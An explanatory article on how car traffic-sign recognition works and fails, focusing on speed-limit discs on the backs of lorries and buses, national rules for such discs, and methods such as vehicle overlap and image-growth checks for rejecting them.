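# How cars misread traffic signs: stickers on vehicles, logos, projections, reflections and tampering

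## How a car reads a traffic sign, and four ways it goes wrong

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the camera and software with which a vehicle finds, reads and applies traffic signs. A forward-facing camera films the road, a computer searches the images for signs, and the result appears as a small icon in front of the driver. According to Shah's *Traffic sign recognition explained*, the first car with a camera that read speed signs was the 2008 Opel Insignia; earlier systems took the limit from a stored map. The technology is now common, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of it at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. New cars in the European Union must have Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA), which determines the speed limit and either warns the driver or limits the car's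 speed. A camera normally supplies at least part of the speed limit information.

A wrong icon is a nuisance, but the error becomes more serious when other functions use the sign reading. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, can take its target speed from that reading. Mobileye (2023), whose chips provide sign recognition to dozens of carmakers, warns that a misread limit could trigger the brakes and cause a rear-end collision.

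### One sign, from camera to dashboard

Take a round 50 km/h sign, 0.6 m across, on a post at the edge of the road. In every image the software first looks for regions that could contain a sign and draws a box around each. This step is detection, and its difficulty depends largely on how big the sign appears. For a simple camera the size follows from similar triangles:

w = f × D / Z

Here w is the width of the sign in the image, in pixels; f is the focal length of the lens, also in pixels; D is the real width of the sign and Z its distance. With f = 1,200 pixels, the 0.6 m sign at 30 m is 1,200 × 0.6 / 30 = 24 pixels wide, which leaves little detail for reading a number. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with over a million images in 454 categories, puts every sign image smaller than 30 by 30 pixels into a separate low-clarity test.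 The example sign reaches 30 pixels only when the car is 24 m away. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the chipmaker Qualcomm that looks for signs up to 200 m ahead, where they can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. At that distance the example sign would be only 3.6 pixels wide, so detecting signs that far away requires a longer lens, a finer sensor or larger signs.

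By this formula, a 1.2 m sign at 60 m also fills 24 pixels, and so does a 0.3 m copy at 15 m. Lazar and colleagues point out that a single image from a single camera cannot separate size from distance. They add lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance directly. A camera on its own has to use the image's growth from frame to frame, which gives the time to contact (distance divided by closing speed).

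The software then classifies the sign by cutting out the box and assigning a label, here "speed limit 50", usually with a confidence score. Some networks do detection and classification in one pass, but the two tasks can still fail separately.

The methods for both tasks have changed almost completely since the first systems. Traffic authorities chose sign colours and shapes to stand out, so early programs kept only pixels of the right red or blue, or searched the edges in the image for circles and rectangles. *Modular Traffic Signs Recognition Applied to On-Vehicle Real-Time Visual Detection* (Moutarde, Bargeton and colleagues, 2007) describes a system of the second type. It found circles (for European signs) or rectangles (for American ones) in grey images, cut out the digits and passed them to a small neural network. Fixed rules like these work well only in good light, and US speed signs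 are black on white, which leaves almost no colour for a filter to detect.

*Traffic Sign Detection for U.S. Roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014) reported that methods that learn from examples had largely taken over because they coped better with real-world variation. The learned detector in that study found 93.6% of stop signs but only 47.7% of US speed-limit signs. It still relied on image features designed by people. Convolutional neural networks have since replaced these with learned features, and *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) names the YOLO family of detectors as a popular choice. Manufacturers keep their systems closed, so it is generally not known which network a particular car runs.

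A learned model works less well on roads unlike those in its training examples. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on roads in 14 European countries, where it reached an average precision of 0.55 (a score that combines finding the signs with placing boxes around them accurately; 1 is perfect). It scored only 0.38 on recordings from more than 60 countries. Training on the wider collection raised the score to 0.65.

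A car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches. The smallest signs that Møgelmose and colleagues tried to detect were 15 pixels wide, a size the example sign reaches at 48 m. At 50 km/h, the car takes about three and a half seconds to travel from there to the post, which gives more than 80 frames at 25 frames a second. Tracking software links detections of the same object in successive frames into a track, so the system handles each physical sign once and can combine many readings of it.

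Linking the detections is hard because the sign's image grows faster as the car approaches. At 108 km/h, the image of the example sign widens by 6 pixels a second when it is 60 m away and by 96 pixels a second at 15 m. Many general-purpose trackers assume that an object moves across the image at constant speed, which works for a pedestrian but fails for a sign in the last tens of metres. Lazar and colleagues therefore run two motion models side by side on every track, one that allows for acceleration and one that also allows for changes in acceleration.

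The simplest way to pool the readings is a majority vote. For each possible label k, the software computes

c(k) = (frames with label k) / (all frames in the track)

and takes the label with the largest share. If 17 of 20 frames give 50 and three give 80, the answer is 50. Keller, Sprunk and colleagues, in *Real-time Recognition of U.S. Speed Signs*, a 2008 system from Siemens and the University of Freiburg, used this rule. Their classifier was wrong on 8.6% of single sign images. In the road test, with voting, it got two of 79 detected signs wrong, or 2.5%. The two figures come from different recordings, so the comparison is rough, but the direction is what one would expect.

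Once the system has a reliable "50", it still has to decide whether the limit applies to this car. The Qualcomm pipeline uses lane geometry from a map to discard signs that are too far from the drivable road. It also discards signs more than 100 m ahead (about 3.3 seconds at 108 km/h) and signs that face the other way. A last classifier checks whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane only, fits the car's path. Mobileye's *ISA Overview* (2024) describes a product that can also go into buses and lorries and that takes the type of vehicle into account. The installer enters the vehicle category, and a table converts every sign in the official catalogue into the legal speed for that category.

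Many systems then combine the camera's reading with the limit stored in a digital map, which is called map fusion. The map still has a limit where a tree hides the sign or weather has worn it down, and the camera picks up roadworks and electronic signs that no stored map contains. In the prototype tested in *Joint Interpretation of On-Board Vision and Static GPS Cartography*, the map took over when the last camera reading was too old, provided that no road with a different limit ran close by. The Mobileye product, however, uses satellite positioning to find its location but no map data.

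Finally, the car shows the driver what it has read. In the three cars with speed-limit recognition that Wang and colleagues tested, all from model year 2023 or 2024, a new limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign. A limit starts at its sign, and with an earlier display, drivers would be more likely to speed up too soon. A stop sign has to appear on the display before the car reaches the sign. Systems differ in how long they display a limit. Mobileye keeps it until the camera detects a new speed-limit sign, while Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* clears it after a set distance or when the driver indicates and turns at a junction. With Mobileye's rule, a wrong reading can stay on the display for many kilometres on a long road without signs. A driver who exceeds the limit Mobileye displays gets a visual warning within 1.5 seconds and a sound after three to six seconds.

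### The four errors

Each of these steps can fail, and the failures fall into four kinds that call for different remedies.

A missed sign is a real sign that the system never reports. The standard example is a lorry blocking the camera's view of the sign. Missed signs were by far the most common failure in the French road test of Moutarde and colleagues. Their system missed 29 of 281 speed signs, mostly because noise or an obstruction spoiled the digits. When a sign is missed, the driver sees the old limit or none, though a map can often supply the missing one.

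In a misclassification, the system finds a real sign but mistakes it for a different one, for example reading a 50 as an 80. This happened twice in 281 signs in the French test, so even early systems rarely made the mistake on clean signs in daylight.

A false detection occurs when the system mistakes another object, such as a round company logo with a red border and a number in it, for a traffic sign. The correct output is "none of these", and a classifier produces it only if its designers trained it on enough objects that resemble signs but are not signs.

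The last error is the wrongly applied sign, where the system correctly reads a genuine marking that does not apply to the car. This happens regularly at motorway exits. The camera of a car in the next lane picks up a 50 sign beside the exit lane, and the display drops to 50 although the car is going straight on. Mobileye says that off-ramp signs commonly cause errors in basic systems. A speed disc on the back of a lorry, which states the lorry's own limit, can cause the same error.

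A car with a perfect classifier would still make this last error. A classifier maps the pixels inside a box to a label, and "50" is the correct label for a 50 sign whether the sign governs the exit lane or the lane beside it. To tell whether the limit applies, the car needs information from outside the box, such as the lane it is in, the arrow on a plate below the sign, the class of vehicle and the time of day. In Mobileye's table, for example, an end-of-limit sign, which has no number on it, means 80 km/h outside towns and 50 km/h within them for a large bus in France. More accurate classification does not fix this error and may make it slightly worse, since a better system will detect the exit sign from more lanes and from further away.

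An exit speed limit applies only if the driver takes the exit, which happens a second or two after the camera has read the sign. Bargeton and colleagues added a lane-change detector so that their system holds back an exit-lane limit until the car moves into that lane. After that, the system accepts lower limits and ignores higher ones. A patent, *Device and method for traffic sign recognition*, describes a similar approach that compares the sign's position with the start and end of the ramp, checks whether the car is turning off, and suppresses the alert if the sign concerns only the ramp.

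The French prototype also met a case where the map failed to correct the camera. The test car had left the main road and was on the exit lane, where the limit was 50. The camera picked up an 80 sign to its left that applied to the main road. The map also gave 80, because of an error in placing the car on the road network. A method that only weighs the camera against the map would fail here whatever the weights, because both gave the same wrong limit. The rule about ignoring higher limits on an exit lane gave the right answer.

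The line between misclassifying a sign and applying it wrongly is not entirely fixed, because some restrictions are printed on the sign itself, where a system can read them. For US roads, Moutarde and colleagues used a second network to examine the area above the digits and reject signs such as truck speed limits. Mobileye reads text to find weight classes and school hours. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the general direction and says sign recognition should output a driving rule, not just a category. That helps when the condition is written next to the number, but an unmarked disc on the back of a lorry has no such text.

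### Confirmation over several frames

An old and effective defence against false detections is to report a sign only after several consecutive detections in about the same place. This removes most errors caused by things like leaves or reflections, which may look like a sign in one frame but not in the next. If an accidental detection occurred at a given spot in 5% of frames, independently each time, the probability of three in a row would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Real errors are not independent, because successive frames look alike, so the true gain is smaller but still large.

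Early published results support this, with important caveats. Keller and colleagues reported one false alarm every 42 seconds, counting a sign as detected once the system had tracked it for more than two frames. That is about 16 false alarms in 673 seconds of test footage, which contained 80 real signs. Each recording ran only from when a sign came into view until the car had passed it, so the rate applies to approaches to signs and cannot be converted into one for ordinary driving.

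A year earlier, Moutarde and colleagues had required a confident reading in two or three nearly successive frames and found no validated false alarms in about 150 minutes of French daytime video. This is a much better result, though this footage, too, was chosen around moments when speed signs were visible. The true rate could also still be above zero. If false alarms come at random, a system that averages one every 50 minutes would produce none in 150 minutes about one time in twenty.

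Møgelmose and colleagues measured the effect of tracking most directly. On video with 139 physical signs, requiring a sign to appear in about three frames left only three false tracks, and the system still followed 136 of the real signs. They concluded that tracking suppresses nearly all false positives and matters more than the last two or three percentage points of detection accuracy. But they tested it on stop and warning signs, which have strong colours and distinctive shapes, and not on speed limit signs, where their detector produced 1.64 false positives per frame.

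In a newer test, Lazar and colleagues used a modern detector with a single-frame precision of 0.66, meaning that 66 of every 100 boxes matched a labelled sign. Their full tracker, designed for traffic signs, raised this to 0.71, so 29 of every 100 boxes still matched no labelled sign. An off-the-shelf tracker reached 0.72 but missed more signs. These figures are not comparable with those of 2014, because this test counted boxes in individual frames, used deliberately difficult scenes and included signs out to 200 m, whereas the older one counted whole tracks of easy signs. The 0.71 should not be read as the share of correct icons on a dashboard, but it does suggest that many of a current network's false detections persist across frames, so tracking cannot remove them.

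Confirmation doesn't filter out a logo on a wall, because it only tests whether a thing is still there in the next frame, and the logo is. If the detector accepts the logo in 95% of frames, the probability of three acceptances in a row is 0.86, and the car gets dozens of chances as it approaches. The logo stands still, grows in the image exactly as a sign of its size would, and produces a long, clean track. A majority vote makes the error worse, because many identical wrong readings produce a high confidence. Requiring ten frames instead of three would delay the recognition of every real sign and still let the logo through. Confirmation also fails to filter out an exit-lane sign or a disc on a lorry, because the detector reads these correctly in every frame.

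Some current cars keep a sign in memory for much longer than ordinary tracking, which drops an object less than three seconds after it disappears. Wang and colleagues parked four cars in front of a sign, showed it for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the cars past the spot. In every run, three of the four still responded as if the sign were there. They kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. This helps when a lorry blocks the view after the first second, but it also means that one second of steady detection of a false sign can be enough to put the wrong limit on the display.

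## Speed-limit discs on the rear of lorries and buses

A loaded lorry often has a lower speed limit than a car on the same road. The difference depends on the lorry's weight, which is hard to judge from behind, so several European countries make operators display the limit on the back of the vehicle for police and other drivers to see. The limit applies only to that vehicle, so a car behind that adopts it as its own limit is applying the sign wrongly.

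### What the law requires

In France, any vehicle with a special speed limit because of its weight or use must show its maximum speed or speeds at the rear under Article R413-13 of the highway code, according to OPPBTP's *Article R413-13 du Code de la route* (2022), a commentary from the building industry's safety body. An order of 23 November 1992 lists the vehicles that carry these discs. New limits for lorries, graded by weight, took effect a week later, according to a minister's answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A lorry's limit also changes with the type of road, so a vehicle of between 3.5 and 12 tonnes carries two discs, a 90 and an 80, and a camera behind it records two different limits side by side. A driver who leaves the discs off risks a fine of up to €150.

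Italy requires speed markings on more kinds of vehicle. Provincia di Biella's *Art. 142* (2022), a provincial copy of the highway code article on speed, limits lorries over 12 tonnes to 70 km/h outside towns and 80 on motorways. For lorries of 3.5 to 12 tonnes and buses over 8 tonnes, the limits are 80 and 100 respectively. Farm and construction machines on tyres are limited to 40. All of them must show their maximum speeds at the rear, and in a combination the numbers go on the trailer or semi-trailer. Mopeds, vehicles carrying explosives and some military vehicles are exempt. The fine for a missing marking is €26 to €102.

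Ordinary Spanish lorries need no disc. The vehicle regulations in BOE (1999), the official gazette, require a speed plate called V-4 on special vehicles such as tractors, on vehicles that need a special permit to use the road, and on the vehicles of certain drivers with personal restrictions. The usual legal limits for special vehicles are 25, 40 and 70 km/h. Under *Clarificación método inspección señal "V-4 Limitación de velocidad* (2023), inspection guidance from AECA-ITV, the association of Spanish test stations, a tractor with a limit of 40 km/h passes with a plate that reads 40 or less, so the plate may not match even the tractor's own limit.

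Spain's traffic code also shows why such a plate does not bind the driver behind. As amended by BOE's *Real Decreto 465/2025, de 10 de junio* (2025), it requires drivers to obey the signs immediately to their right, above the carriageway or above their lane. If there are none, drivers going straight on or turning left must obey those immediately to their left. A plate on a tractor straight ahead is in none of these places, but while a car overtakes the tractor, the plate is to the car's right, where a roadside sign would be. Even then, the plate still does not bind the driver, because the code makes the road's owner responsible for installing traffic signs and authorising any others, whereas the V-4 plate belongs to the vehicle.

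In Belgium, Vias institute's *Arrêté ministériel du 1er décembre 1975* (1975) requires the speed plate on a vehicle to reproduce road sign C43, the ordinary speed-limit sign, at a diameter of 21 cm. The Swiss disc also has black figures on white inside a red border, according to the copy of the vehicle ordinance on the legal database Omnilex. Swiss cars on studded tyres must also have an 80 disc at the rear, and according to Omnilex the driver must remove it or cross it out when the studded tyres come off.

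The table gives the legal dimensions. The last column gives the distance at which the marking appears 24 pixels wide to the 1,200-pixel camera from the earlier example. A 60 cm roadside sign appears that wide at 30 m.

| Marking | Diameter | Border | Height of figures | 24 pixels wide at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian speed plate | 21 cm | red, 3 cm | 7 cm | 10.5 m |
| Swiss disc | 20 cm | red, 2.5 cm | 8 cm | 10 m |
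| Swiss disc for motorcycles | 10 cm | red, 1.2 cm | 4 cm | 5 m |
| Spanish V-4, reduced version | 10 cm | black, 0.5 cm | 7 cm | 5 m |

French lorries probably carry discs of similar size, since the supplier AAIS lists magnetic ones 20 cm across in its product sheet, *Magnet disque de vitesse pour poids-lourd*.

The Spanish plate has a thin black rim instead of the red ring on the others, which should help a detector that has learned to look for red tell it apart from a road sign. The difference would help less in a system like the early French prototype, which searched for circles in grey images. At night, the Spanish and Belgian plates light up much as road signs do. Spanish V-4 plates must have a retroreflective white surface, which returns light towards the headlamps, and the red border of the Belgian plate must also be reflective.

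Germany has a 100 km/h plate for buses and trailers, and school buses in Australia carry a 40 km/h sign. Unlike the rest, the Australian sign can set a legal limit for the drivers behind the bus.

### When a camera can read a disc

The small size of some discs gives some protection against misreading. A driver who stays two seconds behind a lorry at 90 km/h is 50 m back, and at that distance a 20 cm disc is less than five pixels wide in the image from the camera in the table, far too small to read. The camera gets close enough to read the disc mainly in queues and while overtaking.

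Suppose the software can use a disc once it is 15 pixels wide, which happens at 16 m. A car at 130 km/h gains 11 m every second on a lorry at 90 km/h. If the disc leaves the edge of the picture when it is 6 m ahead, the software can use it for about 0.9 seconds, or a little over 20 frames at 25 frames a second. A system that waits for two or three matching frames would get them almost at once. However, the digits on a Belgian plate are only a third as high as the disc is wide, or five pixels when the disc is 15 pixels wide, so a system could well mistake an 80 for a 60 as well as applying the limit to the wrong vehicle.

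A sharper camera makes the problem worse. A lens long enough to show a 60 cm sign 10 pixels wide at 200 m would show the lorry's disc 15 pixels wide at 44 m, which is close to a normal following distance. The disc could then stay readable for as long as the car followed the lorry, perhaps many minutes.

### Evidence from manuals and drivers

The best evidence that production cars mistake these discs for road signs comes from carmakers themselves. Honda says its system may display a higher or lower limit than the real one when, for example, a lorry ahead has a speed-limit sticker on its back.

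Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, from a 2026 owner's manual, includes the entry "A sign is attached to another vehicle". The 2025 manual for another Kia model has the same entry. Both manuals list it under signs that do not conform to the standard, next to signs placed between a main road and its exit. This grouping is odd because a Belgian speed plate is a faithful copy of the standard sign.

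These entries are some evidence that the error occurs, since a manufacturer has no obvious reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But the warnings also protect the company, so it may list a condition because an engineer thought of it, even if no customer has encountered it. Kia's list has more than 20 conditions, including speed bumps and newly built roads. Neither Honda nor Kia says how often the error occurs, which markings cause it or how long the wrong limit stays on the display.

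A Tesla owner in Sydney has complained that the car still picks up the 40 signs on the backs of buses, both when it passes a stationary bus and when it follows a moving one. A 40 sign on a stationary bus looks much like one on a post, but a sign that keeps pace with the car for several hundred metres cannot be standing at the roadside. If the account is right, the car either did not use that clue or did not rely on it enough. The same owner reports that the car picked up a 70 limit from a side road at a tunnel exit and a 40 limit from a bus lane near the Harbour Bridge, so it seems to have had general difficulty working out which signs applied to it. But this is one person's recollection, with no recording or software version, and some of the bus readings may have been correct, because the sign on a bus can be binding.

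Even without a measured error rate, we can work out what rate would be tolerable. If lorries in the slow lane are 500 m apart on average and the car is 40 km/h faster, it overtakes 80 of them an hour. An error on 1% of lorries would put a wrong limit on the display about once every 75 minutes, which most owners would notice on a long trip. At 0.1% it would happen once in 12.5 hours of motorway driving, and many owners would never connect the wrong limit with the lorry they had just passed. A tester would have to pass several thousand lorries to confirm a rate that low.

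### A 90 disc on a 130 km/h motorway

The normal motorway limit for cars is 130 km/h in France, as Assemblée nationale's *limitations de vitesse* records, and in Italy. In this example, a car in France is overtaking a 16 m lorry at exactly that speed. The lorry has a 90 disc on its rear and is travelling at about 90 km/h, because newer French goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes must have a speed limiter set to that figure, according to another answer in the Assemblée nationale. The car misreads the disc as a road sign when it is 15 m behind the lorry.

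In a car that only displays the limit, only the icon changes, from 130 to 90. A driver who knows the road will ignore it. If the system holds each limit until the next speed sign and that sign is 20 km away, the wrong number stays up for more than nine minutes, and each further lorry can cause the same error again. Foreign drivers who rely on the icon because they don't know the local rules are the most likely to believe it.

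If the car also warns of speeding, it now treats the driver as 40 km/h over the limit. With Mobileye's timing, a visual warning appears within 1.5 seconds, when the front of the car is at most 2 m past the lorry's tail. The sound follows after three to six seconds, when the car is level with the cab or up to 36 m beyond it. The driver therefore hears the alarm at about the time they are judging whether to pull back in. The alarm does not slow the car, but a driver who hears enough false alarms may switch the warnings off and lose the correct ones too.

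When cruise control follows the detected limit, however, the target speed drops to 90 km/h in the middle of the manoeuvre. If the system slows the car at 1 m/s², roughly the effect of lifting off the accelerator, the car takes 11 seconds to reach 90 km/h. It gains 62 m on the lorry in that time, enough to finish the pass with about 30 m to spare. At 2 m/s², which is gentle braking, the car gains only 31 m. It reaches 90 km/h with its nose level with the front of the lorry and then stays beside it in the overtaking lane at the same speed.

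A car following two seconds behind, also at 130 km/h, would take about nine seconds to hit the slowing car if its driver did not brake. At a one-second gap, which is common in a busy overtaking lane, it would take six. An attentive driver can avoid a collision in either case, so the rear-end collisions that Mobileye has warned about are mainly a danger to people who are looking at a phone or following much too closely. An Italian disc would increase the danger, because lorries over 12 tonnes display limits of 80 and 70 km/h.

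The effect of misreading a disc depends largely on whether the car changes its speed without the driver's confirmation. If the driver has to confirm each new limit, they can simply ignore the mistaken prompt. Kia's function can adjust the car's speed, and Kia warns that it may fail to "control the driving speed properly". That warning applies to every fault on Kia's list, not only to signs on vehicles.

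A digital map with a limit of 130 stored for that stretch could expose the error. But the car cannot always use the map's limit instead of the camera's reading, because the European Commission's ISA regulation gives a numeric sign that is physically present priority over other information in the car. The car should ignore a 90 disc on a lorry but accept a temporary 90 sign at roadworks, and the two can look the same to the camera.

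On the motorway the error is on the cautious side, since the false limit is below the true one. In a town the false limit can be above the true one. When a car waits 5 m behind a lorry at a red light, a 20 cm disc appears 48 pixels wide in its camera image, larger than most roadside signs ever do, and stays in view for hundreds of frames. If the car reads the disc's 90 as the limit, it displays 90 in a street with a limit of 50, and a speed warning does not sound at 70. Cruise control that follows the limit keeps its distance while the lorry is in front, then accelerates towards 90 when the lorry turns off. The driver gets no alarm or unexpected braking, and cruise control normally accelerates when the road ahead clears.

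## How a system tells that a sign is mounted on a vehicle

A Belgian or Swiss speed disc has the colours and figures of a road sign, so a classifier is unlikely to reject it. The software has to check the disc's surroundings, movement and size. It can test whether the disc lies inside the outline of a vehicle, whether its image grows as fast as that of a fixed object, and whether its size and height suit a roadside sign. It can also wait until the car has passed the sign before showing the limit. A stored map of places where cars misread things can help with a logo on a building, but not with a disc on a lorry, because the lorry moves.

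### Overlap with a detected vehicle

Many cars that read signs use the same camera to find vehicles for collision warning. The software then has a box around the lorry as well as one around the disc, and it can compute

overlap = (area of the sign's box that lies inside the vehicle's box) / (area of the sign's box)

A disc in the middle of the back of a lorry gives 1, and a sign on a post well clear of the lorry gives 0. The check works from a single image, so it can also be used in a queue at a red light, where neither the car nor the lorry is moving.

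The check cannot work if the vehicle detector misses the lorry, because there is then no box to compare the disc with. A miss is more likely when the vehicle has an unusual shape, such as a tractor pulling a low trailer. It can also happen late in overtaking. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, taken with the 1,200-pixel lens of the earlier examples, the far side of a lorry in the next lane leaves the picture when its tail is still about 9 m ahead. The disc can stay in view until about 6 m, so only part of the lorry is in the picture when the disc appears largest.

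A system can also make the opposite error and reject a real sign. On a right-hand bend, a sign on a post 30 m ahead can appear directly in front of a lorry 60 m ahead, which gives an overlap of 1. A lorry seen at an angle also doesn't fill its rectangular box, so a distant sign can show in an empty corner. A system that rejected every sign with a high overlap would therefore miss some valid limits. It is safer to use a high overlap as a reason to check whether the sign moves with the vehicle.

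### Growth of the image

The time to contact with a roadside sign is the time until the car draws level with it. Stein (2006), in *System and method for detecting obstacles to vehicle motion*, a Mobileye patent, calculates it from two images:

T = Δt / (S − 1)

Here Δt is the time between the images, S is the object's size in the later image divided by its size in the earlier one, and T is measured from the later image. The formula holds because the size of an object's image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the car closes on the object at speed c and the object is at distance Z in the later image, then S = (Z + cΔt) / Z = 1 + Δt/T. The software doesn't need the focal length or the object's real size, because both cancel out.

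Stein points out that T is infinite when the gap stays constant and negative when it widens. Neither can happen with a sign on a post while the car is driving towards it. A system can therefore tell that a disc is mounted on a lorry when the lorry keeps pace with the car or pulls away from it.

Recognising that a sign is mounted on a vehicle takes longer when the car is slowly catching up with that vehicle. Suppose the car drives at 100 km/h and a lorry 30 m ahead drives at 90 km/h. Suppose also that the lorry is 2.5 m wide, its disc is 0.2 m across, and the camera's focal length f is 1,200 pixels. The disc then appears 8 pixels wide, as does a 0.6 m roadside sign 90 m away. The car closes on the lorry at only 2.8 m/s, so the time to contact is 10.8 seconds. It approaches the roadside sign at 27.8 m/s and draws level with it in 3.2 seconds.

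| Time | Disc on the lorry | Roadside sign | Tail of the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.0 pixels | 8.0 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 0.5 s | 8.4 pixels | 9.5 pixels | 105 pixels |
| 1 s | 8.8 pixels | 11.6 pixels | 110 pixels |
| 2 s | 9.8 pixels | 20.9 pixels | 123 pixels |

After one second, S is 1.10 for the disc and 1.45 for the roadside sign. The formula then gives 9.8 and 2.2 seconds, the correct remaining times.

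After half a second, the two widths differ by only about one pixel. If each measured width can be wrong by half a pixel, the disc may seem to have grown by as much as 1.4 pixels and the roadside sign by as little as 0.5, so the software could confuse them. After a full second, the ranges no longer overlap, because the disc seems to have grown by at most 1.8 pixels and the sign by at least 2.6. Waiting that long does little harm here, since the roadside sign is still 62 m away.

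At this distance, the disc grows too little between consecutive frames to measure reliably. *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface*, by Horn and Fang, gives the example of an object 100 pixels wide and 100 frames from contact. It grows by one pixel per frame, so estimating T to within 10% requires measuring widths to better than a tenth of a pixel. At 25 frames a second, the disc grows by only 0.03 pixels per frame. When Horn and Fang checked their results by hand on video from a car, they could not measure the growth between consecutive frames, so they compared images ten frames apart.

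*Edge Computing for Real-Time Near-Crash Detection for Smart Transportation Applications* (2020) describes a similar problem with the boxes that neural networks draw, where noise often hides the change in size between two consecutive frames. Its method fits a straight line to the widths from many frames and divides the current width by the line's slope to get the time to contact. The width of an approaching object follows a curve, so the line is an approximation that works best over short periods. A rough answer is enough for sign recognition, which only has to distinguish about three seconds from about eleven.

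Horn and Fang calculate the time to contact without boxes, using changes in brightness across a whole region of the image. In their tests on synthetic video, the estimates were up to 20% off at long times to contact and less than 10% off at shorter ones. That would be accurate enough for the example, but a disc 8 pixels across contains only about 50 pixels, far fewer than the truck images in those tests.

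### Why overtaking is the hard case

Slow growth does not by itself prove that the disc is moving. A fixed object 300 m away would also have a time to contact of 10.8 seconds at 100 km/h, but it would have to be 2 m across to appear 8 pixels wide. The software can make this calculation for any sign, because it knows the car's own speed. If the sign is really on a vehicle, the width that it calculates is

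apparent width = D × v / (v − u)

where D is the real width, v the speed of the car and u the speed of the vehicle that carries the sign. In the example this is 0.2 × 100 / 10 = 2 m, which is absurd for an ordinary speed-limit sign.

A larger difference in speed makes the apparent width much more plausible. With the car at 130 km/h and the lorry at 90, as in the French overtaking example, it is 0.2 × 130 / 40 = 0.65 m. The 0.2 m disc on the lorry then grows in the image at almost the same rate as a 0.6 m roadside sign. When each is 15 pixels wide, the disc is 16 m away and 1.4 seconds from contact, and the sign is 48 m away and 1.3 seconds from contact. Half a second later, the disc is 23 pixels wide and the sign is 24. The match is exact whenever the lorry travels at two-thirds of the car's speed, for example at 80 km/h when the car is doing 120.

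Better measurement cannot remove this ambiguity because, as Horn and Fang note, the image moves in exactly the same way if all distances and speeds are multiplied by the same factor. A small disc nearby that the car approaches slowly can therefore look the same as a large sign further away that it approaches fast. To tell them apart, the software needs a distance from another source or an object of known size in the picture, and the lorry can provide both. If the disc were a fixed sign 0.65 m wide, the back of the lorry would have to be a fixed object more than 8 m wide.

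### The distance from collision warning

*Detecting and recognizing traffic signs* (Stein, Shachar and colleagues, 2011), Mobileye's US patent 8,064,643, describes a camera system that reads signs and warns of collisions. The patent notes that lorries in some countries carry a speed limit on the back. In claim 3, the collision-warning function measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. If the suspected sign changes size in step with that distance, the system attributes it to an object attached to the vehicle and flags it as irrelevant.

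A single camera can measure the distance because the lorry stands on the road. Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007), in *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a Mobileye patent application, start from the point where the vehicle's lower edge meets the road surface. On a flat road, the distance to that point is

Z = f × H / y

where H is the height of the camera above the road and y the number of pixels between the horizon and the lower edge. With a camera 1.3 m above the road (another assumed value), the lower edge of the lorry at 30 m is 52 pixels below the horizon.

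This estimate is sensitive to small movements of the car. If the nose dips or rises by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the lower edge shifts by about 10 pixels relative to the assumed horizon, and the calculated distance becomes 25 or 38 m. According to the application, the main causes of inaccuracy are errors in the position of the horizon and of the lower edge, and roads that are not flat.

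The software relies on a lorry's width staying constant. It estimates the real width in each frame and smooths the results with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with every new measurement. Once the width W is well established, the software calculates the distance as Z = f × W / w, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and w is the lorry's width in the image. At 30 m, the 2.5 m wide tail spans 100 pixels, so an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by only 0.3 m.

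The test in claim 3 now takes one multiplication. At the start of the example, the disc's width times the distance to the lorry is 8 × 30 = 240. One second later, the lorry is 27.2 m away, the disc is 8.8 pixels wide and the product is still 240. For the roadside sign, the product rises from 240 to 315 in the same second, so the sign cannot be attached to the lorry. The test also works for the overtaking car, because the disc always grows by the same percentage as the lorry, whatever the two speeds. It also works for the sign in front of a lorry on a bend. If the sign is 30 m away and the lorry 60 m, half a second of driving makes the sign's image 86% wider and the lorry's only 2% wider.

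The software doesn't need to know the distance, because it can compare how fast the sign and the vehicle grow in the image. In the table above, the disc and the tail both grow by 10% in the first second. Stein, Shachar and colleagues (2015) describe this version of the test in *Detecting and recognizing traffic signs*, a continuation of the same patent. The collision-warning function often has these measurements already. Dagan, Mano and colleagues compute the time to contact from the size and position of vehicles in the image in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*.

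The two functions may need different images. Reading a sign against a low sun requires a different brightness setting from finding a lorry, so the patent divides the frames between the functions. In its example, the camera captures 60 images a second and the processor handles 15. When a possible sign appears in a frame taken for sign recognition, the software also tracks it through the frames taken for the other function, without altering their brightness. This gives the software more measurements of the sign, some of them from the same images in which it measures the lorry.

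Claim 3 refers to a "lead vehicle", which normally means the one ahead in the same lane. That leaves out a lorry being overtaken in the next lane, where the camera gets its closest view of a disc and errors are most likely. The patent also describes a more general test, which allows for the car's own movement and then rejects anything that does not move as a static sign would. But during overtaking, a disc can move almost exactly as a larger static sign would. The system can cover this case if it tracks vehicles in every lane and compares each suspected sign with the vehicle around it.

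The patents show that Mobileye's engineers knew about the problem by December 2007, when they filed the first application, but not that any car on the road uses the check. The claims granted in the 2015 continuation cover brightness settings and capture rates, not the test for signs on vehicles. Honda and Kia still list signs on other vehicles as a limitation in manuals written many years later, so their systems either lack such a check or have one that sometimes fails.

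### Parked lorries and stopped buses

No test based on movement can distinguish a sign on a parked vehicle from a sign on a post. If a car approaches a stationary bus 30 m ahead at 50 km/h, a disc on the bus is 2.2 seconds from contact, the same as a sign on a post at that distance. The disc appears to grow at the same rate as the bus, but so would a sign on a post right beside it. Shah mentions signs on the backs of buses among those that may confuse some systems.

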